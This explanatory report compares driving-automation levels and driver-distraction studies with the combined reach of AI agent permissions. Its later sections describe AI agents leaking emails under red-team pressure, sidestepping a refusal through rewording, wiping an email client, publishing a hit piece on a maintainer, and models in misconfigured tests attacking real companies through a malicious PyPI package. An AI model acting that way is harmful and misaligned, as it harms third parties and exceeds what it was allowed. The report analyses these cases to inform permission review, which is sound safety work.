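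Like the UN regulation, the Chinese standard applies to a car based on the systems installed in it. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) reported that a draft completed in April 2026 covered passenger and goods vehicles "equipped with" one of the three kinds of system. The approved standard also deals with use. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists requirements for data recording, user instructions and user training, as well as for the system's functions. Assessors will use track tests, road trials and a document review.

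### Rules for reporting a crash

After a crash, a regulator can ask what the car was doing. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires US manufacturers to report certain crashes. NHTSA issued the order on 24 April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025. The reporting duty lasts for three years from the date of issue.

NHTSA takes its definition of Level 2 from the April 2021 edition of J3016, so SAE International's newer edition does not automatically change it. In NHTSA's summary, a Level 2 system "can control both steering and braking/accelerating simultaneously under some circumstances". The word "can" makes this a test of capability, so a car with such a system is a "subject vehicle" even while parked.

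A crash must be reported only if the Level 2 system was also engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the crash's end. The crash must have happened on a public road and involved a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The manufacturer has five days from learning of the crash to report it. If the manufacturer does not, NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

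NHTSA treats the system as engaged if the driver tried to engage it within those 30 seconds, even if the car rejected the attempt. It makes more sense to count only attempts to engage a Level 2 system, since the definition is there to establish whether one was engaged. Read literally, though, the definition might also cover an attempt to switch on adaptive cruise control alone, because it refers to "an ADAS" (advanced driver assistance system), which NHTSA defines as either Level 1 or Level 2.

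NHTSA now also uses the type of system engaged before a crash to decide which crashes to include in its published charts for Level 3 to 5 systems. It used to go by whether the car was equipped with such a system. If a car has both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature, a crash with only the Level 2 feature engaged would otherwise be counted as a crash involving the Level 3 feature.

UNECE uses a different cut-off, the moment of the collision. It defines a collision as a "safety-critical occurrence" if the DCAS or one of its features is on at that moment, even in stand-by, and either someone needs medical attention or a safety device such as an airbag deploys.

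If the car's two features form a single DCAS, the two tests can give opposite results on the commute. If the car crashes at 8:24 and its airbags go off, lane centering has been in stand-by for three minutes. UNECE's definition covers the crash because the system is still on. NHTSA's does not, because only speed control has been engaged during the last 30 seconds. If the driver instead switches everything off at 8:40 and has the same crash ten seconds later, NHTSA requires a report, but UNECE's definition does not cover the crash. If only the features engaged at impact count, the car is at Level 1 in the first crash and Level 0 in the second.

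## What drivers do when speed and steering are both automated

An investigator who knows that both features were engaged before a crash still doesn't know whether the driver was watching the road. J3016 gives the driver that job at Level 2, just as it does at Level 1. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, quote the Level 2 duties from the standard's 2016 edition. In short, the driver:

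- performs the remainder of the DDT, meaning whatever the system does not do;
- supervises the system and intervenes when safety requires it;
- decides when to engage and disengage the system, and takes over the whole DDT at once whenever necessary.

SAE International's list of driver duties for Level 1 is almost the same as for Level 2, but "the remainder" is larger because it includes either steering or speed control. With both features engaged, the driver still completes object and event detection and response (OEDR), plans manoeuvres and signals, but doesn't continuously steer or control speed.

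Automating steering as well as speed could make drivers worse at supervising, because steering by hand alerts them when their attention lapses. A driver who looks at a phone for too long while using only adaptive cruise control will feel the car drift. If lane centering is also on, the car usually stays in its lane, and the driver may notice nothing wrong until a hazard appears that neither feature can handle.

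### Three possible explanations

If drivers look away from the road more with both features engaged than with one, automated steering might cause most of the increase. Drivers using lane centering alone would then look away about as much as drivers using both.

Alternatively, the important change might be that the driver no longer controls either speed or steering manually. Each feature alone would then have a modest effect, and the two together would have a larger effect than their separate effects added together.

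The features may also not be the cause. Drivers may use both mainly on easy roads, where they would look away more in any car.

Researchers need four conditions to tell these explanations apart: no automation, speed control only, steering only, and both. They also have to assign the conditions instead of letting drivers choose, and test them on comparable roads. The order should vary between drivers, since people become bored or more confident as an experiment goes on.

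### Mental workload

The experiment in Young and Stanton's *Automotive automation* (1997) met all of these requirements. Thirty people drove a simulator at the University of Southampton for ten minutes in each of the four conditions, in random order, following a car at 70 mph on a road with oncoming traffic. When they had attention to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated matchstick figures were similar, so more correct answers meant more spare attention. After each drive, they rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

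The same researchers published further workload results in 2004, summarised in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016). The table shows the averages from both years. The bottom row gives the score that would result if the two features' effects simply added up.

| Automated | Correct answers, 1997 | Workload, 1997 | Workload, 2004 |
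|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 106 | 63.3 | 57 |
| Speed only | 114 | 61.4 | 44 |
| Steering only | 179 | 35.4 | 41 |
| Both | 215 | 19.6 | 12 |
| Both, if the effects added up | 187 | 33.5 | 28 |

In every column, automating both speed and steering freed up more attention or reduced workload more than the two separate effects added together. Automated speed control gave drivers 8 more correct answers when they were steering, but 36 more when the car was steering. Young and Stanton did not test the size of this extra effect statistically, though the 2004 averages have the same pattern.

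The results are less consistent on whether automating steering matters more than automating speed. In 1997, automating steering accounted for most of the change, and speed control alone made no statistically significant difference. In 2004, the two features had similar effects on their own, and workload fell to a very low level only when drivers had both. Having no manual control left seems to matter in both sets of results.

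Drivers in the 1997 experiment felt that speed control alone forced them along and kept them from slowing down for corners as they normally would. This may help explain why the features interact, since the problem would matter less once the car also handled the corners. De Winter and colleagues likewise found that drivers considered automated speed control more frustrating than driving manually.

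The second of de Winter and colleagues' two experiments also tested all four conditions, with 27 participants on an urban route. However, drivers changed gear by hand in the manual condition and had an automatic gearbox in the others, so any difference between manual driving and driving with a single feature could come partly from the gearbox. Comparing driving with one feature to driving with both avoids this problem.

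A driver with a low workload may still supervise well, since they could use their spare attention to look further down the road. The matchstick task could not show whether drivers would do this, because it gave them something else to attend to.

### What drivers do with the spare attention

In *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012), 49 people each made three motorway drives of about 45 minutes in a simulator at the University of Leeds. They could watch a DVD, read a magazine, do a puzzle, eat or listen to the radio whenever they chose.

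Everyone drove manually first. On the second drive, 25 people had adaptive cruise control and the other 24 had automatic steering. On the third, everyone had both. The table shows the average share of the journey during which a DVD was playing.

| Group | Manual | One feature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed control first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Automating speed control alone barely changed how much video people watched, while automating steering alone increased it about elevenfold. Carsten and colleagues suggest that this is because steering requires drivers to keep reading the road ahead, whereas controlling speed on an open motorway mostly requires reacting to changes. A driver who only has to manage the speed can check for a vehicle ahead and then look away for a few seconds.

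The DVD figures support the steering explanation more than the 2004 workload scores do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on any drive (p = 0.09 on the second and 0.08 on the third). The rise within the steering group, from 1.6% to 18.0%, was significant.

The fixed order of the trips is a bigger problem for judging the combination. Drivers always had both features on their third trip along the same 55 miles of road, so they might have been bored enough to watch a film whichever features they had. Carsten and colleagues chose this order to study how experience with one feature carries over to two. They measured eye closure to check for fatigue and found no consistent increase, but this doesn't rule out boredom.

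They also told drivers that the automation was 100% reliable, but asked them to take the same care as on a real road. Drivers using a real Level 2 system should expect it to miss things, so they would probably watch less television than the drivers in the experiment did.

In the third drive, both groups had the same features engaged, yet the group that started with automatic steering watched nearly twice as much. This suggests that the order in which drivers get used to the features may also affect their behaviour, even though the order in which they switch them on doesn't change the automation level.

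### Four weeks on real roads

A distracted driver is in no danger in a simulator, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, worked with the MIT AgeLab to study people using a real car for a month.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering to it. The researchers used cameras to record when drivers handled electronic devices or took both hands off the wheel, and counted either as disengagement.

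According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers at first were about equally attentive whether they drove manually, used adaptive cruise control or used Pilot Assist, which automates both speed and steering. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start. Reagan and colleagues found that disengagement with adaptive cruise control alone remained similar to or lower than in manual driving.

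The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes Ian Reagan of IIHS as saying that drivers became over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. This is partly because the car can steer itself, since nobody can safely let go for long in a car that can't. Handling a phone is a fairer comparison because a driver can do it in any mode.

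*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to three groups totaling 29 drivers. A journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, appeared in 2025. In the second fortnight, drivers again had higher odds of distraction or hands-free driving with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two groups became more disengaged over time, while the third was highly disengaged from the start.

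It is hard to say why the third group differed. Those drivers had a later version of the software, which steered more continuously than the first and gave more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. Their training had emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups' had emphasised its limits. The researchers had also changed the commuting requirements for taking part.

Across all driving modes, drivers in the three groups had both hands off the wheel for 0.1% to 0.7% of the time analysed, so even a large relative increase in hands-free driving can amount to a small share of a journey. They spent 12% to 23% of the time on tasks involving the eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

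The Volvo's lane centering works only with adaptive cruise control engaged, so neither study had a steering-only condition. Switching from adaptive cruise control to Pilot Assist both automated the steering and removed the driver's last continuous control task, so the researchers cannot tell which change mattered.

Drivers also chose when to use each mode. The 2024 analysis included only limited-access roads and speeds above 25 mph, which removes some of the difference in driving difficulty, but a driver who wanted to send a message may still have switched on Pilot Assist first. The growth in disengagement over the month is harder to explain this way, unless drivers also changed when they used the system.

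### A larger study with a different answer

Russell and colleagues, working for NHTSA, found no such increase. Each of 120 drivers around Washington, DC, borrowed one of ten cars (two each of five models) for four weeks, and together they drove 216,585 miles. Trained reviewers watched 15-second video samples from periods when both features, one feature or neither was active.

Drivers were doing nothing besides driving in 34% of the samples with neither feature active, 38% with one and 40% with both, so if anything, they did other things slightly less often with more automation. The relationship was not quite statistically significant after adjustment for road type, traffic, weather and driver characteristics (p = 0.0506). When drivers were doing another task, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both features active and 11.2% with one, a difference that was also not significant.

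The findings differ from IIHS's partly because the teams counted different things. Russell and colleagues counted talking to a passenger and monitoring or adjusting the instrument panel as non-driving tasks, although a Level 2 driver may look at the panel to check what the automation is doing. IIHS's measure was narrower and closer to actual neglect. But NHTSA's study had twelve times as many drivers as the first IIHS study and five car models instead of one, so its results are less likely to depend on a few people or one car's design.

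Differences between the cars' steering features may also have made the comparison less clear. Drivers expected these features to keep the car centred, but Russell and colleagues say most of the systems could not. Some steered only when the car approached a lane marking, much like lane keeping assistance. Adaptive cruise control combined with such a feature is Level 1 under J3016. Some of the driving with "both features" active was therefore probably not Level 2, and drivers would have had good reason to keep steering.

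### Taking over when something goes wrong

Complacency matters most when the driver has to step in, and it can begin with a single automated feature. Young and Stanton describe an earlier simulator experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed to detect that the car ahead was braking, and a third of the participants hit that car. The participants still had to steer, so having one manual task left did not guarantee that they would notice the failure in time.

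Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked under two levels of automation. They found a "striking increase" in reaction times compared with manual driving. But they took the manual times from earlier data, so differences between the experiments could explain some of the increase.

Drivers' responses also depend on how visible the problem is. De Winter and colleagues presented drivers with an event that needed a response about once every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly to a pedestrian crossing the road or a lead car braking, but often missed an automation failure when their car was moving slowly. In one test, the car slowed for a red light, but the automation stopped working 12 to 20 metres before the junction, so the car would roll through unless the driver braked.

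Russell and colleagues measured how drivers on real roads responded to alerts to steer or put their hands back on the wheel. In 118 of the 449 alerts they sampled, the driver's hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted within five seconds in 95 of these cases, taking 0.94 seconds on average, and put a hand back on the wheel in 83. Several of those who ignored the alert were watching the road and appeared to be testing how long the car would keep steering.

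These results are mostly reassuring, but with an alert, the driver has less supervising to do. Level 2 drivers have to respond to alerts and also notice obstacles that the car has not detected. Someone who responds to every alert within a second can still miss such an obstacle.

### What the crashes and near-crashes can show

Russell and colleagues recorded 5 crashes and 66 near-crashes. They found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the number of active features.

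| Features active | Miles | Crashes | Near-crashes | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 70,340 | 1 | 12 | 0.18 |
| One | 50,454 | 0 | 11 | 0.22 |
| None, above 40 mph | 42,431 | 0 | 7 | 0.16 |
| None, below 40 mph | 53,360 | 4 | 36 | 0.75 |

The five crashes provide almost no evidence about the combination. Four happened at low speed with no features active. In three of these, the car struck a kerb or median, and the other was a minor collision while parking. In the fifth crash, a driver tried to enter a buses-only toll lane and hit the gate. Both features had been active shortly before, but the driver had already overridden them by braking. Nobody was hurt in any of the crashes.

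The near-crashes are more useful, although the statistical comparison excludes those that happened below 40 mph with no features active, which leaves 30 near-crashes and one crash. Russell and colleagues compared the three rates above 40 mph and found no significant difference (p = 0.68).

With so few events, the researchers could have missed a halving or doubling of the near-crash rate compared with manual driving. If the events are independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rate with both features is about 0.4 to 1.9 times the rate with one feature, and about 0.4 to 2.8 times the rate with no features above 40 mph. The study is therefore evidence against a very large increase in near-crashes, but not against a moderate one.

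Seventy thousand miles of driving is too little to measure the rate of serious crashes, which are much rarer than near-crashes. Reagan and colleagues cite US federal investigations of several fatal crashes in which inattention during partial automation played a major part. Those investigations don't show how often poor supervision is fatal, because investigators do not examine uneventful journeys.

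The table also shows that the event rate depends heavily on the road. With no features active, the rate was more than four times as high below 40 mph as above it. The rate with the combination was over 60% lower than in all manual driving, but most of that difference comes from where and how fast people were driving.

Restricting the comparison to speeds above 40 mph removes only part of this problem. The odds that drivers activated the features were about twice as high on a controlled-access interstate as on a business or industrial road, and about half as high in rain as in clear weather. Russell and colleagues adjusted the event rates for drivers' age and gender, but not for road type, traffic or weather.

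Easy roads can bias the results in two directions. They make near-crashes less likely, which makes the combination look safer, but they also give drivers more opportunity to look away, which makes it look more distracting. A field study could find both effects even if the features didn't change how people drive.

NHTSA's study also doesn't show the separate effects of automated steering and speed control, because its "one feature" row pools the two. Russell and colleagues report that the Tesla could run its speed control alone but not its steering, while the Infiniti could do the reverse. Comparing one feature with both therefore mixes the effects of the feature and the car.

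### A field experiment that could separate the explanations

Having researchers decide when the features are used on real roads would solve the problem of drivers choosing where to use them. The AAA Foundation's *Drivers arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* describes such an experiment, in which 71 people drove four cars on two roads with and without Level 2 automation. But the experiment did not test either feature alone, so it could not show whether combining them had an effect beyond their separate effects.

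A fuller experiment would use cars that can run lane centering and adaptive cruise control separately. Each driver would have a month with neither feature available, a month with each one alone and a month with both, in an order that varied between drivers. The researchers would compare all the motorway driving in each month, including when drivers left an available feature off. If they compared only the driving with features on, the results would again be affected by drivers choosing to use them in easy conditions.

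If steering matters most, the month with lane centering alone should look much like the month with both features. If having no manual control matters, disengagement should rise more in the month with both features than one would expect from the two single-feature months. If drivers' choice of easy roads explains the earlier findings, all four months should look much the same. Of the five models in NHTSA's study, only the Audi and the Volvo let drivers use either feature alone, and using speed control without steering took extra steps.

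## What an agent can bring about with several permissions together

Adaptive cruise control and lane centering each do the same job when used together as when used alone. Agent permissions, however, can together allow an action that none of them allows alone. For example, an agent that can read a folder and send email can email the folder's contents to a stranger.

An agent's reach is everything it can bring about with a given set of permissions, including by using one tool's result in another. It covers things the agent has never done and things nobody wants it to do, however unlikely the agent is to do them.

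### Granted, loaded and used

Suppose the building manager asks the example agent to rename some files in the project folder. To keep the model's input short, the program that runs the agent might load only the file tools for this job, and the agent might use only the renaming tool. The agent would still have permission to use both files and email.

These lists resemble a car's installed, available and engaged features, but a different list matters for agents. J3016 bases the automation level on the engaged features, whereas the list of used tools shows very little about what an agent can do, since an agent that sent no email all month could have sent one on any day. The loaded tools limit what the agent can do in a session, as long as it cannot load others. If it can request the email tool at any time, the limit is set by the granted permissions.

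Memory can weaken this limit. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, keeps notes in files that the model receives again later. With notes like these, the example agent could record the project's budget in a session on Monday, when only the file tools are loaded, and email it in a separate session on Tuesday, when only the email tool is loaded.

Tools also differ greatly in how much they allow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents unrestricted access to a shell, a text interface for running almost any program on a computer. The agents sometimes got past obstacles by installing software or writing small programs. Because an agent with a shell can make new tools, the shell may let it do more than twenty narrow tools would.

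### How one tool's result becomes another's material

An agent's tools can combine even if no one has connected them, because each tool's result goes back to the model. When the example agent reads the budget spreadsheet, the figures become part of the model's input. The email tool accepts whatever text the model writes, so the model can copy the figures into an email.

In conventional software, a programmer usually has to write the step that takes data from the spreadsheet and puts it in an email. A reviewer can then find that step in the program and ask whether it should be there. With an agent, the step may exist only while the model is performing it.

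*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists "irreversible tool chains" among the ways that agents can fail. The monthly report is an example of a chain that can become irreversible at its last step. The agent can correct a wrong total in a saved file, but it cannot take back the message once it has emailed the total to the client.

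### Computing reach step by step

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how capabilities combine. The model has a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or booking a hotel, and a list of rules. Each rule has a set of required capabilities, S, and a set of resulting capabilities, T. A rule "fires" only when every capability in S is present, and it then adds every capability in T. Once present, a capability remains available, even after it is used.

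In a diagram of the model, the capabilities are nodes and the rules are arrows. An ordinary arrow runs from one node to another, so it can show that one capability leads to another but not that a result needs two capabilities at once. Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several nodes together.

The set of everything reachable from a starting set A is its closure, written cl(A). To compute it:

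1. Begin with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose preconditions are all in the current set, and add the results of those rules.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

The process must end because the number of capabilities is finite. It is also fast, since its running time grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph.

Spera's worked example is an invented travel-booking system with 12 capabilities and 8 rules. It starts with two capabilities, understanding the traveller's request and retrieving their profile. The table shows what each round adds.

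| Round | New capability | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight search, hotel search, visa check | Understanding the request |
| 2 | Price optimisation | Profile, flight search, hotel search |
| 3 | Flight booking | Price optimisation, visa check |
| 3 | Hotel booking | Price optimisation |
| 4 | Itinerary | Flight booking, hotel booking |
| 4 | Travel insurance | Flight booking |
| 4 | Local recommendations | Hotel booking |
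| 5 | Discounted package | Flight booking, hotel booking, travel insurance |

After five rounds the system has all 12 capabilities. If it had started with only the request, it would have stopped after the first round with four, and if it had started with only the profile, it would have stayed at one. Starting with both therefore gives the system 12 capabilities, compared with a total of five from starting with each separately.

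Only one of the eight rules, the one for price optimisation, uses the profile. But both kinds of booking depend on price optimisation, and everything after them depends on the bookings. A single rule that joins two capabilities can therefore enable an agent to do much more than what the rule itself produces.

### Two safe sets that are unsafe together

Spera's central theorem is that joining two safe sets of capabilities does not always produce a safe set. A set counts as safe if its closure contains none of the capabilities that someone has forbidden beforehand.

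The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. There is one rule: u₁ and u₂ together produce f. The closures are:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe;
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe;
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

The same reasoning applies to one agent with two permissions and to two agents that pool what they can do. A reviewer who considers u₁ and u₂ separately can be right to approve each one and still end up with an agent that can reach f.

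The proof depends on the rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any forbidden result would follow, step by step, from a single capability in one of the original sets, so that set would already have been unsafe.

Under the theorem, combining permissions is not always dangerous. For example, if no rule joins permission to convert currencies with permission to check the weather, having both adds nothing beyond what each provides.

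Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, because removing capabilities never lets more rules fire. Ten permissions can form 1,023 combinations, but if the closure of all ten contains nothing forbidden, neither does the closure of any smaller selection, so the others don't need to be checked. Checking the permissions two at a time would be less reliable, since a rule might need three.

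When the closure of a set contains something forbidden, the next step is to find which permissions are responsible. Spera defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the three-capability case, this set is {u₁, u₂}, so the two permissions are responsible only in combination. If one permission were enough to reach f, the minimal unsafe set would contain only that permission, and the agent's other permissions would be irrelevant.

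### The reach of the example agent

The example agent's file permission needs splitting into reading and writing, because they contribute different things. Suppose also that the email tool sends only text that the model supplies and cannot attach a file by itself. The main rules are then:

- reading puts the folder's contents into the model's input;
- writing creates files or changes them;
- email sends a message to anyone in the user's name;
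- the folder's contents and email together send those contents to anyone.

| Permissions | What the agent can bring about |
|---|---|
| Writing | Create or overwrite files, using the user's instruction and the model's general knowledge |
| Reading and writing | The same, and compile a report from the files in the folder |
| Email | Message anyone in the user's name, using the instruction and general knowledge |
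| Writing and email | Create or overwrite files and send messages, but not send what the folder already contained |
| Reading, writing and email | All of the above, and send the folder's contents to anyone |

Under these rules, the permissions to write files and send email allow nothing together that they don't allow separately, even though they are the two that change things outside the model. The joint result comes from the permission to read, which changes nothing and might look like the safest of the three. Describing the agent as one that "writes files and sends email" would therefore leave out the permission that matters most to the combination.

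The combination of permissions that lets the agent do its job also lets it cause harm. The agent needs to send material from the folder to report to the client each month. With the same permissions, it could send the client the contractors' timesheets or send the whole budget to a rival builder. Forbidding the agent to send anything from the folder would also prevent the monthly report, so a useful limit would have to distinguish between recipients or between files.

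Email is also a broad permission on its own. The agent could write to a contractor in the user's name and accept a quote without seeing the folder. The minimal unsafe set for unauthorised spending therefore contains only email, and removing access to the folder would not prevent it.

An agent's reach depends on its surroundings as well as its permissions. If the project folder automatically synchronises with a shared drive that the contractors can open, the agent can send them a message by writing a file. The agent's permissions have not changed, but the synchronisation adds another rule, and someone who doesn't know about it will compute the wrong closure.

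### How often tools depend on each other

Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to find out how common joint rules are in practice. Spera counted a record as having a joint dependency if some step needed several earlier capabilities together.

| Benchmark | Records | With a joint dependency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 500 | 47.4% | 43.1% to 51.8% |
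| TaskBench DAG | 400 | 36.5% | 31.9% to 41.3% |
| Both | 900 | 42.6% | 39.4% to 45.8% |

Joint dependencies are therefore common in these tasks, and a safety check that follows only one-to-one links would misrepresent a large share of them. But a joint dependency is usually harmless. For example, comparing hotel prices for certain dates would count as one because it needs both the prices and the dates. The 42.6% does not measure the share of records in which an agent reached something dangerous, or the share of permission pairs that are unsafe together.

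The benchmarks also bias the figure upward. ToolBench G3 consists of tasks that need several tools, whereas many requests to a real agent need only one. An office assistant that mostly looks up phone numbers would have far fewer joint dependencies.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling 900 records, not errors in deciding which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and Spera had two human annotators check a tenth of the records. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could have made the same mistakes, and Spera acknowledges that the program could be systematically counting too many or too few. For TaskBench, the benchmark's own labels show the dependencies, so its lower figure is more trustworthy. Spera planned to repeat the count on two further benchmarks, but the paper has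 no results for them.

### Limits and errors in the model

Spera deliberately makes the three-capability case as small as possible and does not present it as a mathematical discovery. Spera acknowledges that privilege escalation (gaining more access than one was supposed to have) through combined capabilities "has been studied in security for decades". The closure calculation is also the same as a method of logical inference that van Emden and Kowalski analysed in 1976. Spera adds the application to agents and their tools, where people often review components one at a time.

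The model also doesn't account for how reliably an agent performs a task. A rule either fires or doesn't, so an agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts has the same reach as one that never fails. It also treats capabilities as permanent, which doesn't fit some permissions. An agent with a €100 gift card can buy either of two €80 items but not both, yet the model would place both purchases in the closure.

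Two of the paper's further theorems are wrong as stated. One is that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, meaning that a new capability adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-capability case is a counterexample. Adding u₂ to an empty set adds only u₂ to the closure, but adding it to a set containing just u₁ adds both u₂ and f.

Let g(B) be the number of capabilities in the closure of B. Then g({u₁}) = 1, g({u₂}) = 1 and g({u₁, u₂}) = 3. Diminishing returns would require g({u₁, u₂}) to be at most 2. The contradiction arises because a joint rule produces increasing returns. Spera's proof uses a result about "rank functions", but the number of capabilities in a closure is not generally a rank function.

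The error matters for a method that Spera bases on the theorem. The method chooses which capabilities to add by repeatedly picking the one with the largest immediate gain, and Spera claims that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose two capabilities can be added. Two of the candidates each unlock one further capability, so each has a gain of two. Another two unlock nothing separately but unlock ten further capabilities together. The method picks the first pair and gains four, while the second pair would gain twelve. It therefore gets a third of the best total and misses the most powerful combination, which a safety reviewer would particularly want to find.

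The other mistaken theorem is that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. But a fast method follows directly from the definition, which is to compute the closure of the set and then compute it again with each member left out in turn. For a set of ten permissions, this takes eleven closure calculations. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be slow, because there may be a huge number of them.

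Neither error affects the central theorem, whose proof uses only the three closures. The test for minimal unsafe sets also still works, and investigators can apply it to real incidents by asking, for each permission the agent had, whether it could have brought about the same outcome without that permission.

### Agents that disclosed email

Shapira and colleagues ran their agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from personal computers, and had an email account, unrestricted shell access and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not try to measure how often agents fail.

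In one test, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash told it that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file of 124 records, including senders and subject lines, and most of the records had nothing to do with the researcher. When the researcher then asked for the text of the messages, Ash supplied nine unrelated emails.

To disclose the records, Ash needed both permission to read the mailbox and permission to reply to people other than the owner. An ordinary email account allows both, so an owner who thinks of "email" as one permission grants the whole minimal unsafe set at once. Whether a case counts as a combination therefore depends partly on how finely someone divides the permissions.

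A test with another agent, Jarvis, shows that an agent's permissions can still allow an outcome that the agent has refused to bring about. The researchers had planted invented personal details in its owner's mailbox. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When the person asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank account and medical details. Jarvis had the same permissions for both requests, and only the wording had changed.

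A single broad permission explains what happened in a third test. A researcher persuaded Ash to keep a secret and then asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After repeated requests, it wiped the email setup on its own machine, which cut off its access to the mailbox but left the email on the provider's server. Ash's owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

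Shell access was enough for Ash to wipe the email setup. Its permission to read and send messages mattered only because without email there would have been nothing to wipe. The lack of a deletion tool did not keep Ash safe either. A narrow tool would have removed one message, whereas the shell let Ash disable the whole email client without doing what the researcher had asked.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

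In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh had closed the request because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. Shambaugh describes the case in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

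The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information. It then wrote and published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. According to Willison (2026), it also replied to the closed request with a link to the post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the case to 11 February.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, in a statement partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the agent could schedule its own tasks and use a command-line tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, create a website, and blog often about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack and did not review the post before it appeared.

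Which permissions were responsible depends on how one describes the outcome. To post something hostile about Shambaugh, the agent needed only permission to publish and the knowledge that Shambaugh had rejected its code. To publish the more damaging attack, which drew on Shambaugh's record and personal information, it also needed permission to search for that material. Both permissions are ordinary for an agent that contributes to software and blogs about it.

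However, the agent's blog was on GitHub's web hosting service, so a single GitHub account probably let it submit code, read Shambaugh's contribution history, reply to the rejection and publish the post. As with Ash's email, the operator may have granted only one permission when setting up the agent, even though the outcome seems to have required several.

The virtual machine and separate accounts kept the operator's personal data away from the agent. This kind of isolation protects what is inside its boundary, but the agent harmed Shambaugh, who was outside it and whose information was already public.

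### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an outside company's tests in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Each model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September 2026, Anthropic added a fourth incident from the same company's tests.

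In one incident, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data, and deleted records. Another model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows an agent's reach growing step by step, much as in Spera's closure calculation. The model:

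1. used the internet connection to register an address with a free email provider;
2. used the address to open an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python software;
3. used the account to publish a malicious package it had written;
4. collected login details from a security company's scanner, one of 15 real systems that downloaded and ran the package during the hour or so it was online;
5. used those details to enter more of the security company's systems.

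Each step supplied something the next one needed. The model could not use the first email provider it tried, because signing up required a phone number and the model had no way to pay for one. It had to look for a different provider.

The attacks needed both a working internet connection and the ability to run commands. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An internet connection without tools for running commands might have allowed other kinds of harm, but not these attacks. Anthropic also found that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as simulated, which helps explain why they carried on.

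These incidents stand out because nobody had knowingly granted the internet access. A reviewer who worked out the models' reach from the written instructions would have left out that access and judged the tests safe. Reach depends on what the surrounding systems let through, whether or not anyone intended it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions online.

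Even a reviewer who knew about the connection could hardly have predicted the whole chain. The fourth step worked because a company that had nothing to do with the test automatically installs new Python packages to scan them for malware. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

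## Rules that judge agent permissions in combination

A reviewer can ask which permissions a particular kind of harm requires without foreseeing every chain of actions that could lead to it. If the harm requires three permissions, refusing any one of them prevents it, even if each is harmless alone. Security researchers wrote rules against such combinations for phone apps long before anyone wrote them for AI agents.

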